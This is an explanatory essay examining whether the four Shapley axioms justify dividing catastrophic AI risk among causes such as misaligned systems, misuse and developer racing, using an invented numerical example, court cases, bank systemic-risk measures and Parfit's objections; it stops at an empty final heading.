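# Do the Shapley axioms fit the attribution of catastrophic risk?

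## What are the Shapley axioms, and what do they say about shares of risk?

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a total among the parties that produced it together. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 in cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can obtain by acting jointly. Economists have since used it to divide profits and costs, and political scientists use it to measure the power of parties in a parliament. Its standing rests largely on Shapley's proof that it is the only rule that meets a few conditions he set for such a division. Textbooks now usually state these conditions as four axioms (efficiency, symmetry, null player and additivity).

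Researchers have recently applied the rule to risk, where the total is the probability or size of a harm and the parties are its causes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses it to divide a rise in cyber risk among risk factors, and *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it to divide the risk of an extreme event among the individual actions of AI agents. Both papers cite the axioms to justify using the rule. But Shapley wrote the axioms for players who divide a gain, and we need a separate argument to show that they also suit causes that together produce a catastrophe.

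### One total, several causes

Dividing an effect among its causes is easy when the causes work separately. If two taps fill a tank, one at three litres a minute and the other at five, it is clear how much water came from each. It is harder to divide an explosion between a gas leak and a spark, because the explosion needs both and so each seems to account for all of it. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, illustrates the problem with a group that earns 1 if every member takes part and 0 otherwise. Each member makes a difference of 1, but the group has only 1 to divide among them.

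Writers on catastrophic AI risk describe causes that resemble the leak and the spark more than the taps. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) sorts the dangers into malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. It treats the race as an environmental or structural cause, a competitive pressure that could drive people to deploy AI unsafely even though this is in nobody's interest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates misuse, misalignment and systemic effects, but mentions scenarios in which misuse enables misalignment or systemic pressures amplify individual failures. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), competition may weaken safeguards and misuse may involve autonomous systems. If these accounts are right, part of the risk exists only because several causes coincide. Working out how much of the total risk is due to the race then requires a rule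 for dividing the risk it produces jointly with other causes.

### The risk function and an invented example

Let N be the list of causes under study and S any selection from that list. The risk function v(S) gives the probability of catastrophe if only the causes in S were present. The baseline is the state of affairs that counts as the absence of a cause, and v(∅) is the risk that remains when all the listed causes are absent. For a race between developers, the baseline might be no competition at all or the ordinary commercial competition of the software industry, and the two would yield different risks and therefore different shares.

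This choice comes before any axiom applies. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey methods that divide a machine-learning model's prediction among its inputs. They judge that the value function (the counterpart of v) is often the most consequential modelling choice in the methods built on the Shapley value. Papers on AI agents already make this choice differently. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events* measures risk against a run in which all the actual actions are replaced by ones that experts marked as safe, while *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) starts from the lowest probability of the outcome that the agents could achieve by acting together to prevent it.

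An example with three causes makes the definitions concrete. M stands for misaligned systems, meaning AI systems that pursue goals other than those people intended for them. U stands for misuse, the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. R stands for racing between developers, who neglect safety to keep pace with one another. Racing has the role of an amplifier: a cause that produces little or no catastrophe alone but raises the risk from others. The numbers are invented, and small whole numbers keep the arithmetic simple. They are no one's estimate. (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which writes a schematic formula for each of its pathways to catastrophe, does not treat its scores as calibrated probabilities either.)

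| Causes present | Risk of catastrophe v(S), per cent |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| M | 4 |
| U | 2 |
| R | 0 |
| M and U | 6 |
| M and R | 10 |
| U and R | 4 |
| M, U and R | 20 |

The marginal contribution of a cause i is the increase in risk when it joins a set S of other causes, or v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). A cause has one marginal contribution for each set it could join. Racing adds no risk when neither of the other two causes is present, 6 percentage points when misalignment alone is present, 2 when misuse of AI alone is present, and 14 when both are.

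Two of these contributions have their own names because people report them so often. The solo effect of a cause is its marginal contribution when no other listed cause is present, which is 4 for misaligned systems, 2 for misuse and 0 for racing. The removal effect is how much the risk falls if the cause is removed and all the others stay. Removing misaligned systems lowers the risk from 20 to 4, so their removal effect is 16. The removal effect is 10 for misuse and 14 for racing.

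Neither the solo effects nor the removal effects divide the 20 per cent into shares. The solo effects add up to 6 points, which leaves 14 unassigned, and the removal effects add up to 40, twice the total risk. This is not a defect, since each number measures the effect of one cause in one setting.

### Joint terms

The solo effects leave out the risk that causes produce only in combination, and the removal effects count it several times. One can measure this risk by giving each set of causes a joint term, which is the part of the risk that belongs to the set acting together and to no smaller set. Game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi. One computes the joint terms starting with the smallest sets. The joint term of a set S is v(S) minus v(∅) and minus the joint terms of all smaller sets inside S.

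The joint term of a single cause is its solo effect, which is 4 points for misaligned systems, 2 for misuse and 0 for racing. The joint term of a pair is the pair's risk minus the two solo effects. This is 6 − 4 − 2 = 0 for misaligned systems and misuse, 10 − 4 − 0 = 6 for misaligned systems and racing, and 4 − 2 − 0 = 2 for misuse and racing. All three causes together give a risk of 20. The joint terms of the single causes and pairs add up to 4 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 6 + 2 = 14, so the joint term of the trio is 20 − 14 = 6.

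The joint term of zero for M and U is rounded. When two independent causes can each lead to catastrophe, their combined risk is slightly less than the sum of their separate risks, because sometimes both would have caused the catastrophe and it counts only once. Probabilities of 4 and 2 per cent combine to 5.92 per cent, so the exact joint term would be −0.08 percentage points. In general, the joint term is positive when causes reinforce each other and negative when they overlap or substitute for each other.

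The joint terms explain the excess in the removal effects. Removing a cause stops every combination that includes it, so its removal effect is the sum of all the joint terms in which it takes part. For racing, this is 0 + 6 + 2 + 6 = 14. Adding the removal effects of all three causes therefore counts each pair's term twice and the trio's term three times.

### The Shapley value, computed twice

Shapley's rule averages each cause's marginal contributions over all the orders in which the causes could be added. In each order, the causes are added one at a time, and each is credited with the rise in risk when it is added. The rule averages over all the orders, six for three causes, because the credit depends on the order.

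| Order of entry | M adds | U adds | R adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, U, R | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| M, R, U | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| U, M, R | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| U, R, M | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| R, M, U | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| R, U, M | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 9 | 5 | 6 |

Each row adds up to 20 because its three steps lead from a world with none of the listed causes to a world with all of them, so the averages also add up to 20. The orders are only a way of weighting and don't represent the historical sequence, so the result is the same whether or not racing began before anybody misused an AI system.

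As a formula, with n for the number of causes, |S| for the number of causes in S, and φᵢ(v) for the share of cause i:

φᵢ(v) = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and the fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three causes, this fraction is 1/3 for the empty set (the solo effect), 1/6 for each set containing one other cause, and 1/3 for the set containing both (the removal effect). Racing therefore gets (1/3)·0 + (1/6)·6 + (1/6)·2 + (1/3)·14 = 6. Other weights are possible, such as those of the Banzhaf value, which are equal for all the sets.

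Splitting each joint term equally among the causes that take part in it gives the same shares with less calculation. The share for misaligned systems is their own 4, plus half of the 6 they produce with racing, plus a third of the 6 that all three causes produce together, which gives 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. Misuse's share is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, and racing's is 0 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 6. A cause's solo effect, Shapley value and removal effect therefore differ only in how much of each of its joint terms they include. The solo effect includes none of it, the Shapley value an equal part, and the removal effect all of it.

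| | M | U | R | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo effect | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Shapley value | 9 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| Removal effect | 16 | 10 | 14 | 40 |

Misuse ranks above racing by solo effect, but below it by Shapley value and by removal effect. Racing's Shapley value is 6 points and its removal effect is 14. A government that could end the race and leave everything else unchanged would therefore lower the risk by 14 points, which the Shapley value does not show.

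The computation requires a value of v for every set of causes. That is eight values here and 1,024 for ten causes, and nearly all of them are for situations that nobody has observed.

### The four axioms

The axioms are meant to give a reason for averaging over orders or splitting joint terms equally, each of which otherwise looks like one choice among many. Each axiom is a condition on the shares φᵢ(v) that can be stated without orders or joint terms, and one can accept or reject it separately from the others.

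Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the whole risk above the baseline: Σ φᵢ(v) = v(N) − v(∅). In the example, they must sum to 20. (The standard theory sets v(∅) to zero, so the right-hand side is just v(N).) The name comes from economics, but applied to risk it means only that the shares add up. Even in economics it fits loosely, because the condition implies economic efficiency only in games where two separate groups never lose by merging (Serrano 2007, *Cooperative Games*).

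Symmetry requires equal shares for causes that are interchangeable in v. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every set S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v). No two of the three causes in the example meet this condition. Shapley's own version, set out in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, requires that if the players' names are exchanged, the shares move with the names. A cause's share can depend only on what the cause does to the risk.

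The null player axiom gives a share of zero to a cause that does not change the risk in any combination, so that v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S. Racing has no effect on its own, but it is not a null player because it adds 6 points where systems are misaligned.

Under additivity, a cause's share of a combined risk equals the sum of its shares of the separate risks. If v and w are risk functions for the same causes, and v + w adds their values for each set of causes, then φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w). For example, v and w could give the risks of two kinds of catastrophe that cannot both happen. Serrano considers this axiom to have less normative content than the others and describes it as a mathematical property that keeps the computation simple.

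Some texts, including Shapley's paper, list three axioms where others list four, because they combine efficiency and null player into a single "carrier" axiom. Narahari (2012), in *The Shapley Value*, follows this older form. A carrier is any set that includes all the players with influence. The axiom requires its members to divide the entire total among themselves, so players outside it get nothing.

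### Why only one rule satisfies them

The proof breaks each game into unanimity games. The unanimity game on a set T has value 1 when all the members of T are present, whoever else is there, and 0 otherwise. Airiau proves the necessary lemma in *The Shapley Value*, which is that every game can be written as a sum of multiples of unanimity games in exactly one way. These multiples are the joint terms. In the example, v is the sum of five non-zero pieces, one each for M (size 4), U (2), M with R (6), U with R (2) and all three (6).

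In the piece for M with R, the risk is 6 whenever misaligned systems and racing are both present, and 0 otherwise. Misuse changes nothing, so it is a null player and gets 0. Misaligned systems and racing are interchangeable, since neither adds risk without the other, so symmetry gives them equal shares. Efficiency requires the shares to sum to 6, so each of the two gets 3. The same reasoning divides every other piece equally among the members of its set, and no step involves a judgement about the particular causes.

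Since v is the sum of its pieces, additivity requires each cause's share in v to be the sum of its shares in the pieces. These sums are 9, 5 and 6, so any rule that satisfies the four axioms must give these shares. The average over orders satisfies all four axioms because each order distributes exactly the total, a null player adds zero whenever it enters, interchangeable causes have matching contributions across the orders, and an average of sums is the sum of the averages.

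When v is a probability, a negative joint term, such as the −0.08 above, produces a piece with negative values, which cannot be a probability. The proof still applies the axioms to this piece, as it would to any function on sets. Anyone who accepts the argument in this form must also accept the axioms for such abstract functions, not only for risks that could actually occur.

Additivity matters more to the shares than Serrano's low ranking of it might suggest. A rival rule scales the removal effects of 16, 10 and 14 down in proportion until they sum to 20, which gives shares of 8, 5 and 7. This rule satisfies efficiency by construction, treats interchangeable causes alike and gives a null player nothing, but it fails additivity. Applying it separately to the solo terms and to the rest, then adding the results, gives about 8.9, 5.3 and 5.8 instead. So for someone who accepts the other three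 axioms, the choice between 6 and 7 points for racing depends on additivity, the axiom with the least moral appeal.

Serrano reports a 1985 theorem by the economist H. Peyton Young, who replaced additivity and null player with a condition called marginality, which requires a player's share to be the same in any two games where the player's marginal contributions are the same. Only the Shapley value satisfies marginality, efficiency and symmetry together. Rejecting additivity therefore does not avoid the Shapley value for someone who accepts efficiency and symmetry and thinks that a cause's share should depend only on its own marginal contributions. The proportional rule also violates marginality, because scaling makes the share of racing depend on the removal effects of the other two causes.

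### From players to causes

Shapley devised his value as a number that a player could attach to a game before playing it, not to apportion blame or, primarily, to divide a payoff. *A value for n-person games* (put online by Cambridge University Press, 2009) begins with a gap in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of games. The theory assumes that players can evaluate every prospect that might arise from play. Those prospects should include having to play another game, but the theory had no way to value that for the more interesting games. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes the value as an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as an unbiased measure of a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition that forms at random.

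The 1953 paper assumes, following von Neumann and Morgenstern, that utility is objective and transferable, that games are cooperative, and that the characteristic function v represents them adequately. Each assumption has a different meaning when the players are causes of a catastrophe.

Transferable utility means in practice that players can hand each other something like money. The shares are payments, and a player who gets 9 is better off than one who gets 5. Nobody receives a share of risk in this way. The 9 points assigned to misaligned systems are a figure that an analyst records, and its usefulness depends on what the analyst or a reader does with it.

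Causes also don't cooperate in the sense that matters to the theory. Players can bargain over the division and can decline to take part, and part of the case for the Shapley value builds on this. Serrano describes a bargaining procedure that Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 1996. A player drawn at random proposes a division. If all the others accept, it stands. If anyone objects, the proposer may have to leave with nothing, and those who remain start again. When players' strategies ignore past rounds, the only stable outcome is the Shapley value. This justifies the value for players independently of the axioms, because it shows what division they would reach by negotiating. The justification doesn't extend to misaligned systems, misuse and racing, which as items on a list can't negotiate. The developers behind R could stop racing, but they would then be changing the risk rather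 than rejecting a proposed division of it. The case for using the Shapley value here therefore has to rest on the axioms.

The characteristic function also changes meaning. When the Shapley value is applied to players, v(S) is what the members of S can secure for themselves, and they have good reason to find out. When it is applied to causes, someone has to estimate v(S) by answering a counterfactual question, such as how likely a catastrophe would be if developers raced and people misused AI but no system were misaligned.

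An analyst dividing up risk must also decide what counts as one cause, whereas the players of a game are given in advance. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* lists four sources of risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses three categories, which are adopted for explanatory purposes and expected to overlap. Organizational failure is a separate source on the first list but has no category of its own on the second. The choice of list would therefore change which causes receive a share of the same danger, before anyone had computed the shares.

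The formula can still be used outside the setting it was designed for, since the mathematics requires only a function on sets. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) notes that this generality makes the value suitable for measuring the influence of "abstract players", such as the inputs of a machine-learning model, and describes an active line of work that builds notions of responsibility on it. But the theorem shows only that if shares ought to satisfy the four axioms, then they are the Shapley shares. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events* goes further and concludes from the axioms that its attribution is "unique and fair". The axioms do imply uniqueness, but they imply fairness only if one already accepts that they express what is fair, or informative, in dividing risk among an agent's actions. A proof about functions on sets cannot establish that premise. Sarpong and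 Commey note that, for attribution methods in general, asking which of two conflicting results is correct usually amounts to asking which set of axioms one prefers.

The shares could be used only to rank causes. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* allows for this, remarking that the specific value of a degree of responsibility may have no meaning of its own but can still order events by causal relevance. Yet *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds that the Shapley value is not always reliable for ranking either, at least by the paper's measure, which tests how well a ranking picks out the players that contribute positively. The paper attributes this to linearity, a slightly stronger form of additivity. A linear rule with so few outputs gives the same shares to many different games. With three causes, it reduces seven numbers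 (the risks of the seven non-empty sets) to three shares. In a second world, where misaligned systems, misuse and racing contribute 9, 5 and 6 points separately and never interact, the Shapley shares are also 9, 5 and 6, but ending the race would lower the risk by 6 points instead of 14.

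## Must the shares add up to the total risk, and what does adding up hide?

Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the total risk. Because the shares of 9, 5 and 6 add up to 20, a reader can say that misaligned systems account for nine of the twenty percentage points. The removal effects of 16, 10 and 14 add up to 40, so they can't be read as parts of that total. Dividing the total is useful because measures that ignore efficiency can add up to almost anything, including zero, and because some tasks begin with a fixed sum that somebody has to divide.

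Sempere's *Shapley values* (2019) collects examples of the first problem from debates about how much good donors and charities do. Two donors each give $1,000 to a project that needs both gifts and yields 15 units of benefit. Each donor has a removal effect of 15, so together they seem to have produced 30 units. Removal effects can also add up to too little. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus at roughly the same time, and each would have done it without the other. Both removal effects are therefore zero, and neither man seems to have contributed anything. Scaling can't fix this, because no factor turns two zeros into a positive total. The Shapley value gives each donor 7.5 units and each mathematician half the credit.

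Another of Sempere's cases concerns harm from AI. Suppose that ten people each replicate GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because of worries about misuse, and that each makes a copy freely available. The first release does all the damage, which Sempere sets at 10 million units. If any one of the ten had not released a copy, the damage would still have occurred, so looking only at removal effects would attribute none of it to anyone. The Shapley value assigns 1 million units to each person.

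### Sums that somebody has to divide

Courts have long dealt with such situations. They usually test causation with the but-for test, under which an act is a cause only if the harm would not have occurred without it. This amounts to checking whether the removal effect is zero. In *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) describe how the test fails when more people contribute than the harm requires. Two campers leave their fires burning, the fires merge, and they destroy a lodge that either fire would have destroyed alone. Three people lean on a parked car at a mountain lookout and it rolls over the edge, although any two would have been enough. In an asbestos example by the legal scholar Michael Green, a disease requires 100 units of exposure and 21 companies have contributed 5 units each. Under the but-for test, none of these people or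 companies caused the harm. The Shapley value assigns each camper half of the damage, each person at the lookout a third, and each company 1/21.

A court has to divide the damages as well as measure influence. Ferey and Dehez write in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016) that "the law requires efficiency". The victim should recover the whole damage and, leaving punitive damages aside, no more. One of their cases is Webb v Barclays Bank, decided by the Court of Appeal of England and Wales in 2001. Mrs Webb, whose leg was vulnerable from childhood polio, fell on the forecourt of the bank, her employer. A hospital trust later gave her negligent advice that led to the leg's amputation. The bank settled with her for the full £165,953 and then claimed a contribution from the trust. The court put the damage from the fall at £53,945 and the further damage from the amputation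 at £112,008. It charged the bank with all of the first amount and a quarter of the second, and the trust with the other three quarters.

| | Bank | Hospital trust | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court's division | £81,947 | £84,006 | £165,953 |
| Shapley value | £109,949 | £56,004 | £165,953 |
| Removal effects | £165,953 | £112,008 | £277,961 |

The court's division is a Shapley value with unequal weights, which reflect how much the judges blamed each party for the amputation. With equal weights, each party would have paid half of the amputation damage. The removal effects are higher because Mrs Webb would never have reached the hospital if she had not fallen, so the bank's negligence was necessary for all of the damage. The court had to divide £165,953, so it could not have used the removal effects, which sum to £277,961.

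Ferey and Dehez also ask that each party pay at least the damage it would have caused alone (the solo effect) and at most the damage it added to what the others caused (the removal effect). In Webb, the bank may pay anything from £53,945 to £165,953 under these limits, and the Shapley value falls in the middle of that range. But in the case of the two fires, each camper would have to pay at least the whole damage and at most nothing, which is impossible. The court can still divide the bill equally, but it cannot describe the result as a compromise between limits that both sides accept.

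Bank supervisors need to divide the total risk for a different reason. They impose capital requirements on individual banks, but since the 2008 crisis they have wanted those requirements to limit the risk to the financial system as a whole. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009), in *The systemic importance of financial institutions*, compare the task to that of a risk controller who divides an investment firm's risk capital among its trading desks. The desks' solo risks do not sum to the firm's risk, because positions at different desks may offset or worsen each other's losses. The economists let v(S) be the risk of a system made up only of the banks in S, measured for instance by the average loss in the worst cases, and treat a bank's Shapley value as its systemic importance.

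Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2010), in *Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions*, count it as an advantage that Shapley shares add up exactly to the system's total risk. They contrast their method with CoVaR, a measure of how severe the distress at one bank is when other banks, or the system, are in distress. Individual banks' CoVaRs do not sum to the system's total risk. CoVaR can still serve as a warning signal, but a supervisor who wanted to charge banks premiums covering the expected cost of systemic failures would need numbers that do sum to the total.

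Requiring the shares to add up to the total risk excludes some rules but still leaves more than one. Tarashev and colleagues (2010) compare two procedures that both divide the risk of the system exactly. The first averages how much a bank adds to the risk of each set of banks it could join. The second calculates the bank's expected part of the losses when systemic failures occur. They recommend the first for capital rules, which should limit a bank's effect on the system, and the second for insurance premiums.

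Even removal effects sometimes add up to the total. In another of Ferey and Dehez's cases, three firms pour chemicals into a pond where the salmon die if the total exceeds 75 units. The first firm pours in 50 units and the others 30 each, so the fish die only if the first firm and at least one other pollute. Removing the first firm would prevent all the damage and removing either of the others would prevent none, so the removal effects sum to the total damage. But Ferey and Dehez think it would hardly be fair to make the first firm pay for everything. The Shapley value assigns two-thirds of the damage to the first firm and one-sixth to each of the others.

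### Three models of the same risk

Let two causes, A and B, together produce a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, with no risk when both are absent. The same 10 per cent can arise in very different ways. Perhaps both causes are necessary, as when an attacker needs a stolen AI model and also a laboratory in which to carry out its instructions. Perhaps either is sufficient, as when two developers hold the same dangerous model and one release creates as much risk as two. Or perhaps each cause adds 5 points whatever the other does, because the two lead to different catastrophes that can't both happen. (Two statistically independent causes at 5 per cent each would give 9.75 per cent.)

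| Model | Solo effect of each cause | Removal effect of each cause | Shapley value of each cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes necessary | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Either cause sufficient | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Each adds 5 points | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Removing one cause eliminates the risk in the first model, has no effect in the second and halves the risk in the third. Suppose that removing each cause costs as much as society would pay to reduce the risk by 6 percentage points. In the first model, removing one cause is clearly worth the cost, but removing the other as well would waste money. In the second, removing one cause achieves nothing, and removing both reduces the risk by 10 points but costs as much as society would pay for a reduction of 12. In the third, each removal reduces the risk by only 5 points, which is too little to justify the cost. A planner who compared each cause's share of 5 points with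 the 6 needed to justify removing it would remove neither cause in any model, which would be a mistake in the first.

This result doesn't depend on additivity. In each model the two causes are interchangeable and the total is 10, so any rule that satisfies efficiency and symmetry must assign 5 to each. The Banzhaf value gives the same figures because its weights are the same as Shapley's when there are only two causes.

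### Building a risk up and taking it apart

The first two models are a special case of a general relation, which also holds for causes that are not interchangeable. Every risk function v has a dual, v\*, defined as

v\*(S) = v(N) − v(N without S)

Removing the causes in S from the full set lowers the risk by v\*(S). If A and B are both necessary, removing either one or both lowers the risk by all 10 points. The dual is therefore 10 for each of these sets, which makes it the risk function of the model in which either cause is sufficient. Taking the dual again gives the first model. The third model is its own dual, because each cause always adds 5 points, so removing it always lowers the risk by 5 points.

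The Shapley value is the same for v and v\* because reversing any order of adding the causes gives an order of removing them. Adding racing last, after misaligned systems and misuse, raises the risk by 14 points, and removing it first, while the others remain, lowers the risk by the same 14 points. Shapley's average includes every order and its reverse, so the analyst gets the same shares whether adding causes or removing them.

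The formula shows the same thing. The marginal contribution of a cause i to a set S in the dual is

v\*(S ∪ {i}) − v\*(S) = v(N without S) − v(N without S and i)

The right-hand side is also a marginal contribution of i in the original risk function, but to the set of all causes outside S except i. If S has s members, this set has n − s − 1. Shapley's weight for a set of size s is s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, which stays the same when s and n − s − 1 are swapped. The two sums therefore contain the same contributions with the same weights.

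Applied to the three-cause example, the dual describes a second world with the same total risk.

| Causes present | Original world | Dual world |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| M | 4 | 16 |
| U | 2 | 10 |
| R | 0 | 14 |
| M and U | 6 | 20 |
| M and R | 10 | 18 |
| U and R | 4 | 16 |
| M, U and R | 20 | 20 |

In the dual world, racing alone brings a risk of 14 per cent, but ending the race does not lower the risk while misaligned systems and misuse both remain, because those two already produce the full 20 per cent. The Shapley values are 9, 5 and 6 in both worlds. A government that knew only that racing's share is 6 could not tell whether ending the race would lower the risk by 14 points or not at all.

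Duality hides this difference, but that matters much less for a court, because the harm has already happened and the judge has to decide who pays for it rather than which act to prevent. Ferey and Dehez divide the damage equally both when every wrongful act was necessary and when each would have been sufficient.

### Risks near the ceiling

The gap between shares and removal effects grows when several causes are each likely to produce the catastrophe alone. Suppose two independent causes each have a 90 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe. The world escapes only if neither does, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, so the total risk is 99 per cent. Each cause gets a share of 49.5 points. But removing one cause still leaves a 90 per cent risk from the other, so the removal effect is only 9 points, less than a fifth of the share. The joint term of the pair is 99 − 90 −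 90 = −81, and Shapley's rule adds half of this to each cause's solo effect of 90 to get its share.

A third independent cause at 90 per cent raises the total to 99.9 per cent, lowers each share to 33.3 points and lowers each removal effect to 0.9. The first cause's share was 90 points when it was alone, then 49.5, then 33.3, although its own probability never changed. Its share falls because the total can't exceed 100 per cent, so almost the same sum is split among more causes. Someone who thinks that several routes to catastrophe are all close to certain will therefore report a moderate share for each. Readers may well conclude that closing one of three routes would remove a third of the danger, when by that person's estimates it would remove less than one point.

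### Risk outside the sum

Efficiency leaves the baseline risk undivided. If causes unrelated to AI, such as nuclear war, added 20 points to every row of the example, the total would be 40 per cent, and a risk of 20 per cent would remain when M, U and R were all absent. The shares would still be 9, 5 and 6. Racing's 6 points would be 30 per cent of the 20 points divided but only 15 per cent of the total risk, so a chart that gave a percentage without specifying which total it referred to could mislead by a factor of two.

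The law makes a similar distinction. In Dillon v Twin State Gas & Electric, which Ferey and Dehez discuss, a boy lost his balance on a high bridge, grabbed electric wires that the company had negligently left exposed, and was killed. The court drastically reduced the damages the company owed because he was already falling towards the rocks and would have suffered serious harm anyway. The company was liable at most for the difference between what happened and what would have happened without its negligence.

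An analyst can also move a cause into the baseline, for example by treating racing as a permanent condition and listing only misaligned systems and misuse. Misaligned systems then raise the risk by 10 points if they come first and by 16 if they come after misuse, so their share is the average, 13. Misuse gets 7, the average of 4 and 10. These shares also add up to 20, although racing is no longer listed and its 6 points have gone to the other two causes. So shares that add up to the total are no evidence that the list of causes is complete, because they would add up for any list that began from the same baseline risk.

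### Credit for the past and choices about the future

All ten of the people who released GPT-2 have a removal effect of 0, but it doesn't follow that people should look at shares when they decide what to do. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued against doing so in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he called the idea the share-of-the-total view. In one of his cases, four people must stand on a platform to save a hundred miners, and five people stand on it. Each has a share of 20 lives but a removal effect of 0, because the other four would have saved the same hundred anyway. Now suppose that one of the five could have saved ten other people somewhere else. Going there would have raised the number of survivors from 100 to 110, but someone who compares a share of 20 with a share of 10 would stay on the platform.

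Parfit also describes the opposite mistake. If there are only four rescuers and one could save fifty people elsewhere, that rescuer's share for staying on the platform is 25 lives. A rescuer guided by shares would leave to save the fifty, and the hundred would die.

Sempere's discussion of Newton and Leibniz offers a reply to the first case. If every rescuer gets zero, the measure implies that nobody saved the miners, so something must be wrong with it. Sempere also makes a stronger claim, that agents who each maximise their Shapley value per dollar will together maximise the total good per dollar. In his example, twenty people can join a project that yields 100 units if all of them take part, or each can do something alone that yields 10. Everyone in the joint project has a removal effect of 100, so people who maximise removal effects stay in it and produce 100 units in total. Each person's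 Shapley share of the project is only 5, so people who maximise their shares work alone and produce 200.

Critics of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum answered that shares may be suitable for assigning credit after the fact but not for choosing actions. Parfit's cases support them. Sempere's illustration works because all twenty people switch. If one person leaves while the other nineteen stay, that person destroys a project worth 100 to gain 10. The group would do better to compare its two plans, worth 100 and 200, which it can do without calculating anyone's share.

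Sempere does take into account what people could do elsewhere, but the claim still seems to fail. We can define v(S) as the most lives the people in S could save, whether on the platform or by saving ten each elsewhere. Five people could then save 110 and four could save 100. Each person's share is now 22, which doesn't indicate that one of the five should leave. The removal effect is 10, exactly what the fifth person adds by going elsewhere.

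Allowing for alternatives can also have the odd effect of crediting a party for something it didn't do. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity spends $1 million on bednets, and a government department that would otherwise have spent $500,000 on them spends nothing. The department's share of the benefit is still $250,000. In AI risk, the counterpart would be a developer that would have released a dangerous model if a rival had not done so first. If the analyst listed this developer as a cause, the Shapley value would assign it part of the harm, even though its own release never took place.

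Shares influence choices when people have to pay them. Under but-for liability, the two campers pay nothing if both are careless, so a camper who expects the other to be careless has no financial reason to put out his own fire. *Causation and the incentives of multiple injurers* (2021) finds that the but-for rule can produce an inefficient equilibrium, a stable pattern of behaviour that is worse for society than another available one. It also finds that, when injurers act simultaneously, dividing the damage by the Shapley value and applying the NESS test both give them the best incentives. The NESS test counts an act as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm.

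But payments that add up to the damage don't always create the best incentives. Ferey and Dehez report from earlier work in law and economics that minimising the cost of accidents to society may require payments that total more or less than the damage. With two successive injurers, the first may have to pay for the entire damage and the second for all the damage he added. In Webb, these payments would be the removal effects of £165,953 and £112,008. The victim would then receive too much unless the state kept the surplus, and Ferey and Dehez note that one could still consider it unfair for injurers to pay more in total than the damage they caused. They see a trade-off between fairness and minimising social cost, and suggest choosing the division with the best incentives among those that respect their two limits.

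### Responsibility without a fixed total

Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025), in *Shapley Revisited*, question efficiency for a different reason. They study how much each fact stored in a database contributes to a "yes" answer to a query. Earlier researchers set v(S) to 1 if the facts in S are enough for a "yes" and to 0 otherwise, then divided the 1 among the facts by Shapley's rule. Bienvenu and colleagues examine what each of the four axioms would require of a measure of responsibility.

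They keep symmetry but require it to hold even when two queries have different wording and the same meaning. They also keep the null player axiom, which gives irrelevant facts a score of zero, and add that every relevant fact must get a positive score. They call additivity nonsensical for yes-or-no queries, because the sum of two such functions can reach 2, which is not the value of any answer. They find it reasonable enough for efficiency to require that scores sum to the value of the whole set of facts, but doubt that this value should be 1 for every query and every database. With a constant total, each new relevant fact changes the scores of all the other relevant facts, which makes the scores hard to interpret.

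They propose counting minimal supports instead. A minimal support is a set of facts that is enough for a "yes" but would not be if any fact were removed. Each support has a weight that depends on its size, and a fact's score is the sum of the weights of the supports that contain it. If the weight is 1 divided by the size, two facts that are both necessary score ½ each, because they form a single support. Two facts that are each sufficient score 1 each, because each forms its own support. These scores distinguish two of the models that have identical shares under the usual method, which is possible because the scores sum to 1 in the first case and 2 in the second.

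The proposal is closer to Shapley than it appears, because Bienvenu and colleagues prove that each of their measures is the Shapley value of some other game. With the weights just described, v(S) in that game is the number of minimal supports inside S. The scores still add up to a total, but the total now depends on the number of separate ways to reach the answer.

Their objection applies only partly to risk. A 20 per cent probability of catastrophe is a meaningful total, unlike the arbitrary 1 for a query. After a catastrophe, though, the question is again yes-or-no, and the total is 1 however many causes there were. A saturated risk comes close to this even beforehand, because each additional cause barely changes the total.

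### When the total has to be exact

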